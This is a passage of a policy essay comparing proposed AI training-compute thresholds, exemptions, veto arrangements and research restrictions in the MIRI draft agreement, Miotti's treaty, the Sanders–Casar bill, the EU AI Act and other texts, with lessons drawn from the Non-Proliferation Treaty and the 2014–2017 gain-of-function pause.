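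| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

Someone who rates a catastrophe 100 times as bad as the benefit is good gains from the step to 10<sup>25</sup>, breaks even on the step to 10<sup>26</sup>, and should stop near there. Someone who rates it 10,000 times as bad breaks even on the step to 10<sup>24</sup>. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and a better forecast would not close this gap, because they already use the same forecast. The total risk they accept across all steps is about 1.1% for the first person and 0.011% for the second.

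A reader can't tell from the number in a treaty which kind of disagreement produced it. A drafter with *R* = 100 who thought all these probabilities were a hundred times too low would also choose 10<sup>24</sup>. Two delegations could therefore argue for weeks over a figure without finding out whether they disagree about AI or about how much risk to take. Requiring each to state its forecast and its *R* separately would help.

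The distance between the lines also depends on how steeply the risk rises. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the added risk by a hundred instead of ten, the same disagreement about *R* would move the line only tenfold. Values influence the line most when the danger might begin at almost any level of compute. If everyone knew that catastrophe was certain above 10<sup>26</sup> and impossible below it, nearly everyone would stop just short of 10<sup>26</sup>.

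The formula gives absurd answers at the extremes. Anyone who counts all future generations, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, would set *R* far above 10,000. If *R* is ten billion, the threshold is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 chip performs in about 17 minutes. No sensible drafter would trust the forecast for such small runs or expect to enforce a ban on them.

### Why MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup>

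The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, chiefly to stop people from greatly improving existing models. New training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and supervision, and smaller runs need neither.

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the middle of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

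MIRI didn't think the best models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. In its post, MIRI says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk, and that too low a limit "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". But nobody knows how high is too high, and MIRI considers setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the right decision is to slam on the brakes.

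The comparison assumes that the driver knows there is a cliff and loses little by stopping. Somebody who doubts that ASI is possible, or who urgently needs to get somewhere, might only slow down. In the invented example's terms, MIRI has a high *R* and a gloomy forecast, and the fog justifies hard braking only for people who share at least one of them. MIRI acknowledges that its own figure is a gamble too. States that adopted it would be betting that nobody could train ASI with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the methods available when the agreement began.

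Algorithmic progress gave MIRI another reason to set a low threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. At the threefold rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could then achieve what had taken 3 to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when MIRI wrote. That is roughly the compute used to train near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so much of the safety margin would already be gone when the agreement took effect.

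Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to close to two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that such jumps might come with little warning, whereas steady improvement would give officials time to adjust the limits.

Ease of enforcement is a reason to set the threshold higher. Inspectors would find 100,000 chips working on a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI chose not to give this much weight, but the draft limits unmonitored groups of chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s. A group that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and a cheat would have to keep a run secret for about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. One reader of MIRI's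 post thought it possible that 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about a day of computing on one H100, would be enough for ASI. The reader wrote that no one could practically enforce a limit that low, so any plan should avoid depending on one.

The post also considers a drafter who is worried about job losses. That drafter might set the limit so low that nobody could ever train a better model than those already in use, because even a small improvement could put many people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent only ASI and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which it hopes is some way above today's best models. Because it can't tell how far above, it also recommends a limit below today's best models. The two drafters might therefore sign the same treaty but later disagree about raising the limit. Good evidence that somewhat larger models were safe would give MIRI a reason to raise it, but wouldn't protect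 people whose jobs those models could do.

### What happens above the line

Published thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a factor of 100,000, but much of the spread comes from the drafters' different purposes. The proposal closest to the MIRI draft is a treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would ban AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and have states regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>, for example by requiring outside audits and risk assessments. For the Sanders–Casar bill, The Standard reports a trigger of at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives essentially the same figure.

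Three other texts impose duties instead of a halt when a model crosses their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with heavier duties for the largest companies. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

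| Text | Line in FLOP | What happens above it | Who may move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10<sup>22</sup> | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10<sup>23</sup>, for post-training | Ban | The same |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban | The same |
| Miotti's treaty | 10<sup>21</sup> | Regulation by each state | A future international agency |
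| Miotti's treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on development, possession and use | The same |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10<sup>25</sup>, as reported | Pause until the new department's rules are in place | The secretary, every year |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification, testing and incident reports | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Published safety information and incident reports | The state legislature |
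| S. 2938 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Federal testing before release | The energy secretary, if Congress approves |

Another reader of MIRI's post warned that its ban might meet resistance because its threshold is so far below the European and Californian ones. The reader suspected that those reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis. That may be so, but a legislature could reasonably set a higher or lower threshold for a ban than for a reporting duty, depending on its aims. A company needlessly covered by a reporting rule loses some staff time, whereas a ban would deprive it of the model. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 is closer to a reporting rule than its daily fines suggest, because it sets no pass mark for its tests. A company that had handed over the code, data or models that officials requested could release a model that did badly on them.

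Even two bans at the same figure can differ a great deal. Miotti would forbid possessing and using systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as well as developing them, so GPT-4 would become illegal wherever the treaty applied. The MIRI draft, written two years later, would let people keep using it. If methods improved threefold a year in between, training with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in late 2025 achieved about as much as training with nine times that compute in 2023, so the later draft is looser by that factor.

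### What goes into the count

Developers who want to stay under a limit will look at how officials count operations. Chips can use 32, 16 or 8 bits for each number, and they work faster with fewer bits. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training with fewer bits, so a company could argue that its 16-bit operations count as half or don't count at all. Scher and colleagues avoid this by using the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one. S. 2938 and, by The Standard's account, the Sanders–Casar bill also cover integer operations, so a developer can't escape the threshold by avoiding floating-point arithmetic.

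The counts also differ in which stages of development they include. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever earned a high score. According to the commentary, the 10<sup>23</sup> cap on post-training is meant for models that exist when the agreement begins, but Article II covers any training after pre-training. Article II also gives no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so a developer could try to split one large improvement into many small ones. Inspectors might notice, since they must approve every run above 10<sup>22</sup>.

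A rule with a lower compute threshold isn't always stricter, because rules also differ in how they treat existing models. If fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, a business could fine-tune a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model for its own work and stay within MIRI's 10<sup>23</sup> cap. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. On that description, the bill is more permissive than the MIRI draft about new models between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but stricter about changes to large existing models. Fixing a security flaw is also a modification, but the sponsors presumably mean to allow some repairs, because they want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

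### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and called fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, such as one that covers a certain top percentage of new models. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would cover some models even in a year when every new model was harmless. It also makes little sense for a halt, because there would be no new large models to rank.

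In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure and insufficient by itself. They think the debate over whether capability thresholds would be better is misguided, because regulators can use both.

That defence works well for the EU AI Act or for S. 2938, where the closer look follows. It works much less well for a ban, because a developer barred from training a model cannot show that the model is safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws the same distinction. If a threshold only requires developers to register, the worst result is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Rules that prevent deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change, although compute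 or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. The MIRI draft provides a closer look between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. Above 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would need an official exemption.

Developments since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's case that training compute is a poor measure. OpenAI's o-series models, the first of which appeared in September 2024, showed that a model can do much better on hard problems if it spends more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this extra compute could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. The gains often plateau, and researchers need time to find ways past that, so a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal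 inference compute. But in one published test, performance kept rising as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

Drafters could count inference too, but then the same model might be legal for a customer who asks short questions and illegal for one who lets it work for a week. They could instead keep a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for pre-training and add a second, smaller one. The problem is harder for a halt, since Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing models. They acknowledge that if somebody trained an AI able to cause a catastrophe through inference alone, officials would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

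Hooker and MIRI agree that the link between compute and danger is very uncertain. Hooker concludes from this that a fixed threshold is a bad rule, whereas MIRI concludes that a low threshold is prudent. Further measurements of how ability grows with compute would only partly resolve this disagreement, because the two also worry about different errors. Hooker worries that a rule will burden the wrong models and miss the risky ones, while MIRI worries above all that somebody will train an ASI. A crude limit that stops many harmless projects may still be worth having if one mistake could kill everyone, but it probably isn't if the likely harms are smaller and depend on how people use a model.

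Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a highly promising alternative. It adjusts the raw count of operations for better methods, so a run that uses its operations twice as efficiently counts double. This would address much of the problem of algorithmic progress, but officials would have to know how efficient a company's methods were, and companies guard that information closely. A company close to the threshold would also have an incentive to understate its efficiency.

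### Who may move the line

A fixed threshold becomes looser as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, then in about two years the ability achievable with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP grows as much as if officials had raised the limit tenfold. In the invented example, the cautious drafter who stopped at 10<sup>24</sup> would face the risk originally associated with 10<sup>26</sup> about four years later, without anyone having decided to accept it. Miotti expected this, and the summary of his treaty says that the thresholds will need to come down over time. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to try to stop methods from improving.

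The rules for changing a threshold therefore favour some parties. If research continued in secret under the MIRI draft, or the restrictions had gaps, whichever country wanted a looser limit, the United States or China, could veto any reduction and wait. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids that deadlock but gives a great deal of power to one appointee, the secretary, whose view of acceptable risk might differ from that of the legislators who passed the law.

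Where a threshold triggers supervision instead of a ban, officials also face pressure to raise it. Companies keep spending more on training, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10<sup>26</sup>, with more models added each year than the year before. An agency with a fixed staff would want a higher threshold to keep its workload manageable, just as better methods were giving it a reason to lower the threshold. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose either change, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

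## Who is exempt from a halt?

Drafters can set the same compute threshold for everyone and still exempt some developers from obeying it, or from proving that they do. They might exempt a developer because it belongs to a country's armed forces, does useful work, is small, or is too powerful to coerce. Of these reasons, only small size has much to do with how dangerous the work is. The others depend on judgements about whom to trust, which benefits matter, and how much unequal treatment to accept in order to get a working agreement.

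### Armies and intelligence agencies

The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. If a police force later used a battlefield system against ordinary crime, the Act would apply. The Act's preamble gives mainly legal reasons for the exclusion, which don't imply that military AI is safe: the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for governing lethal force.

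A halt with the same exclusion would need a stronger justification. Its drafters would have to believe that governments are more careful than companies, or that a state's freedom to arm itself in secret is worth the added risk. Anyone who mainly fears a takeover will probably disagree, since an army already has the weapons and chain of command that a takeover would need. If Yudkowsky is right about misaligned ASI, it would kill everyone whether a military or a company built it.

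The ban in the MIRI draft covers militaries. Each member state promises not to exceed the training limits itself and to stop its companies from doing so. Sensitive facilities can get lighter inspection, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may own large groups of chips for work unrelated to AI, and would not want anyone watching them. They admit that the arrangement could hurt the agreement "if it is viewed as unfair".

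A government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at these sites, so the problem is not only one of appearances. As a safeguard, the draft requires owners to switch off any AI hardware whose activity the Coalition Technical Body can't verify. But the United States could presumably veto an order to shut down one of its military clusters, while India or France, which also have secrets to protect, could not do the same.

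The Sanders–Casar bill appears to be stricter. Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and they mention no exemption for the Pentagon or anyone else. However, American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Whether the ban would bind the armed forces therefore depends on how the bill defines its terms, particularly whether "entity" includes a federal agency.

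A ban would be awkward to enforce against the military. A court can't impose the corporate death penalty on the Department of Defense, and federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, would have to charge officials acting on the president's orders. President Trump told the United Nations, according to Roll Call, that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot" and will stay ahead. A president with that aim would have good reason to read an ambiguous ban as exempting the military.

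Even the strictest ban needs some exemption for government. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so its staff would need legal permission to handle systems that nobody else may have.

### Medicine, cars and other useful AI

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its head, the Director-General, deems safe. A carve-out could allow a supervised training run above the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval.

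The Director-General would judge both whether a project might lead towards ASI and whether it is useful enough to justify the remaining risk. Scher and colleagues offer medicine and driving only as examples, but applicants in those fields would start with an advantage over people who wanted to build a better tutor or translator. The Director-General would also depend on the United States and China, either of which could veto the decision. They appoint the Director-General for four years, must agree on any second term, and can jointly dismiss whoever holds the post.

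The AI model Evo 2 shows how hard the judgement could be. The Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, trained it on DNA from across the tree of life, using roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and released it in 2025. Biologists can use it to predict which mutations cause disease. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make it less useful for designing a pathogen.

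A successor of the same size would need an exemption under the MIRI draft, and would have a good case for one because a model of DNA can't plan or hack. But someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic might put it among the first models to stop. The sponsors' press release for the Sanders–Casar bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, cites AI's ability to create "never-before-seen viruses" as one reason for the bill. The same model could qualify for a medical exemption under one text and a ban under the other, even if both sets of drafters understood the biology correctly.

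Exemptions by purpose also give developers a reason to mislabel their work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets states keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. After ratifying it, the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian research organization. The convention has no inspectors, whereas the MIRI draft would have inspectors review a developer's code and data before a large training run began, making it much harder to pass off a general-purpose model as a driving system.

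The EU AI Act has a broader exclusion for science. It exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product reaches the market. That makes sense for a law about products, but a halt with the same exclusion would exempt almost everything it was meant to stop, because every new model counts as research until its developer releases it.

### Hobbyists, universities and small firms

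The MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips is 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Very few individuals own that much hardware, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a collection of old games consoles. A small firm with 40 H100s on its premises might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since many businesses already rent computing power that way.

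Another reason they give for the line is that inspectors can't find everything, and the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips. They point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because outsiders had trouble detecting them. They also think monitoring people's home computers would be morally undesirable, even if it worked.

These reasons would lead to different decisions if training methods improved. Suppose someone found a way to train a dangerous AI on eight H100s. If the exemption exists because small clusters are harmless, officials should withdraw it at once, and Scher and colleagues expect that the limit might have to fall to eight. If it exists because people have a right to compute in private, officials would have to weigh that right against the new danger. If drafters don't state which reason they rely on, officials will have to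 choose one in an emergency.

California's SB 53 instead exempts smaller firms by revenue. A company above its compute threshold must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The legislature was judging who could afford the work. Firms with revenues of $400 million and $600 million might train identical models, but only the larger firm would have to write the plan.

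A revenue test is tolerable for paperwork, but a halt that used one would miss some of the developers it was most important to stop. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated goal of building safe superintelligence. By the following year, the company had raised about $3 billion without selling a product.

### Two states with a veto

The MIRI draft gives the largest privileges to the United States and China, which MIRI says may "perhaps ultimately" remain the only members of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues give a practical reason. Most advanced AI development takes place in these two countries, so no agreement can work without them, and together they could probably bring in nearly every other state. They estimate that even a deal between the two would last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, unless someone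 enforced it worldwide. They add that a small council can change the rules quickly.

All this explains why both countries must sign, but it doesn't settle whether they should govern everyone else afterwards. A defender of the exemption can argue that neither country would stay in an agreement if other states could outvote it on a matter of national survival. The great powers made the same demand in 1945 and got their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The exemption assumes that an unequal halt is better than no halt. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has good reason to accept that, while someone who puts it at one in a million would see two powerful states taking control of an industry.

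A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which might cost $100,000, would have to give the technical body supervised access to its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. An American university would face the same procedure, but one of its inspectors would represent its own government. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, but would not be required to share it with other members.

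The council would also have a good deal of power over the world's chips. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, could not sell chipmaking equipment even to another member state unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. The council could cap the number of AI chips the world produces each year, and one of the verification methods under consideration would let the council disable chips remotely.

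Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison is too generous, because that board has 35 members from every region of the world and none has a veto. Read literally, Article III of the MIRI draft even lets the United States or China block a short-notice "challenge inspection" of its own sites, because the council approves these inspections and decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

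The two powers could still watch each other with satellites and spies, and the draft commits both to checking compliance independently. Other members would have fewer ways to find out whether either was cheating. They would have some influence, since each would send a representative to the division that oversees research restrictions, and a conference would review the agreement every three years. The council could also invite some of them to debate but not to vote. Only council members would contribute to the regular budget.

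Americans, too, could object, because the agreement would give up their country's lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit, and give China an equal say over American training runs. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States. How much the United States would lose depends on what its lead is worth. If MIRI's forecast is right, the country would gain nothing by reaching ASI first, but if ASI could be controlled, the lead might be the most valuable strategic asset in the world.

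The Sanders–Casar bill would affect the balance differently, because American developers would stop while diplomats were still looking for partners. Roll Call reported Casar as saying that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors' answer is partly coercive, since they want the United States to use export controls, among other policies, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Congress's decision would therefore affect countries that had no vote in it.

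### States outside the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, only member states could own AI chips in quantities that need supervision. Article I denies non-members access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members would by default refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines to make them. Access to chips is an incentive to join, as Scher and colleagues describe it, but the same rule also punishes states that stay out.

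The restrictions also reach beyond AI. Members could not sell a non-member any "advanced computer chips" unless the technical body authorized and tracked the sale, and the draft defines these as chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers introduced that technology around 2011, and such chips are in ordinary phones and cars. Officials could approve these sales routinely, but they could also refuse them, and a country that imports all its electronics would find the threat of refusal hard to resist. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member states under supervision, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this as well.

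Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the main nuclear treaty, and accept inspections. But its nuclear inspectors come from the IAEA, an international agency, whereas under the MIRI draft's ordinary rules, a Taiwanese laboratory would need written permission from a Beijing government official present in the room to train a medium-sized model.

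Most states have no prospect of building ASI, so they give up little by promising not to build it, and they gain some protection from anyone who might. Countries such as France and the United Arab Emirates give up more, because their developers have already trained models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and could hope to compete. States without nuclear weapons faced a similar choice in the 1960s.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

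The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, separates nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, from all other members. Five countries qualified as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had held its first test in October 1964. The cutoff had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other country could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

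Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons but must not transfer them or help others make them. All other members promise never to acquire any and must accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. The five don't have to accept inspections, though each has volunteered some facilities for them.

In return, the treaty recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. It also commits all members, including the five, to negotiate "in good faith" towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no penalty for failure. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this than the treaty did, and China has been adding warheads.

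States without nuclear weapons have complained about this ever since. They had some leverage in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out and its members had to decide whether to renew it. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for further promises, including one of a treaty banning all nuclear tests. That treaty opened for signature the next year but has still not taken effect. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has them has joined it.

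India objected to the division itself. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the country's 1998 tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, arguing that the five treated nuclear weapons as essential to their own security while telling everyone else to do without them. Ten years later, at Washington's urging, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on selling to countries that refuse full inspections, because India had become too important to exclude.

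The treaty also served states without nuclear weapons, and the best evidence is that one of them, Ireland, proposed it. Ireland began campaigning for such an agreement at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution calling for one. A small country usually has more to fear from a neighbour getting its first bomb than from a superpower adding to its arsenal, and it can give up its own bomb more easily if inspectors confirm that the neighbour has none. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine states have them.

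American security guarantees and the expense of a weapons programme, among other things, also helped to keep that number down. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's own effect. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. Membership has not protected every country. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined in 1994, after Russia, among others, had promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014.

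Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft on the NPT, but they distribute privileges differently.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged states | The five that tested a weapon before 1967 | The United States, China and anyone they admit to the council |
| Main privilege | Keeping nuclear weapons | Vetoes, and approval of other states' training runs |
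| Who must accept inspection | States without nuclear weapons | All members, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| What other members get | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Supervised access to AI chips |
| Who must agree to an amendment | A majority of members, including all five | Every council member |
| Notice needed to withdraw | Three months | Twelve months |

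The MIRI draft's central prohibition is fairer than the NPT's, since nobody may build ASI. The world has so far survived four more states acquiring nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but Scher and colleagues think that a single ASI in a single country would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so exempting the great powers would defeat the purpose. Drafters can also avoid an exemption much more easily than they could in 1968, because no government yet has an ASI to surrender.

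The MIRI draft shares governing power less equally than the NPT does. The five nuclear-weapon states can block amendments to the NPT, but Brazil doesn't need their approval for its reactors. They also have written obligations to the other members, even if they have met them badly. The MIRI draft would place no comparable obligations on the United States and China. The two could agree to admit new members to the council, but no date or condition would require them to.

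## Which research stays legal?

A cap on compute gradually stops working if research continues, because a developer with better methods could obey the cap and still train a model its drafters wanted to prevent. This may happen quickly. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. Officials could lower the cap and the limit on unmonitored chips, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as training, although they call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea".

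Monitoring chips would miss much of this research. In 2025 Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, studied the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Barnett found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to run larger tests, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. But approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might never need that many chips.

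### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII mainly restricts research on training methods for general-purpose AI, if the research would significantly advance models' abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to reach it. It also restricts research on spreading a training run across many small sites, new ways of making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips.

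Spreading out a training run could hide it from inspectors. Robi Rahman of MIRI simulated this, and MIRI reports that a developer could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, in groups of chips too small to trigger monitoring. Rahman relied on experiments that other researchers had already published, so a ban would slow further progress, but the existing method would remain known. More efficient chips would also help a cheater, because a secret data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Under the draft, legal data centres would lose the energy savings from those chips.

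The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Member states would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. A lecturer at a state university might therefore put the country in breach by explaining a banned method to a class. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties to each country, but suggest that members might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

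Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so even a harmless new method would be illegal until officials approved it. This reverses the usual legal default, which would still apply to smaller runs, where developers could use any method that nobody had restricted.

Which research stays legal depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". A method that saves 5% of the compute in a training run is probably legal under Article VIII, but 22 such savings combined would cut the compute by two thirds, as much as a year of threefold progress. Perhaps for this reason, the commentary on the article is stricter and calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which would include a graduate student's work on a 5% saving.

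The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a broader version of the same article. This *Article VIII* restricts any improvement in training methods, however slight, that makes models more capable or AI cheaper to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and has no exception for particular applications. Both versions are meant to prevent ASI, but they differ in how much ordinary science their drafters would give up to avoid missing something dangerous.

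### The pause on gain-of-function research

American virologists worked under a comparable restriction from 2014 to 2017. It applied to some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism abilities it didn't have before. The controversial kind makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how they might become so in nature. On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US government stopped releasing new money for some of this work. The Department of Health and Human Services defined the pause as covering projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading through their breath.

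The National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* excluded tests on naturally occurring viruses from the definition unless someone could reasonably expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to HHS, the government required contractors to stop work already under way but only asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily.

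Within a week, researchers were complaining to a federal advisory committee, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who studied flu at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said her stop-work order covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland objected to halting research on MERS in the middle of an outbreak. Scientists had no small animal in which to study the disease, and adapting the virus to infect one could count as gain of function.

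The pause stopped 21 projects that fit the government's definition, but officials later exempted 10 of them, all on flu or MERS. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, gave those figures to the New York Times, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. NIH (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the government switched to reviewing risky proposals one by one.

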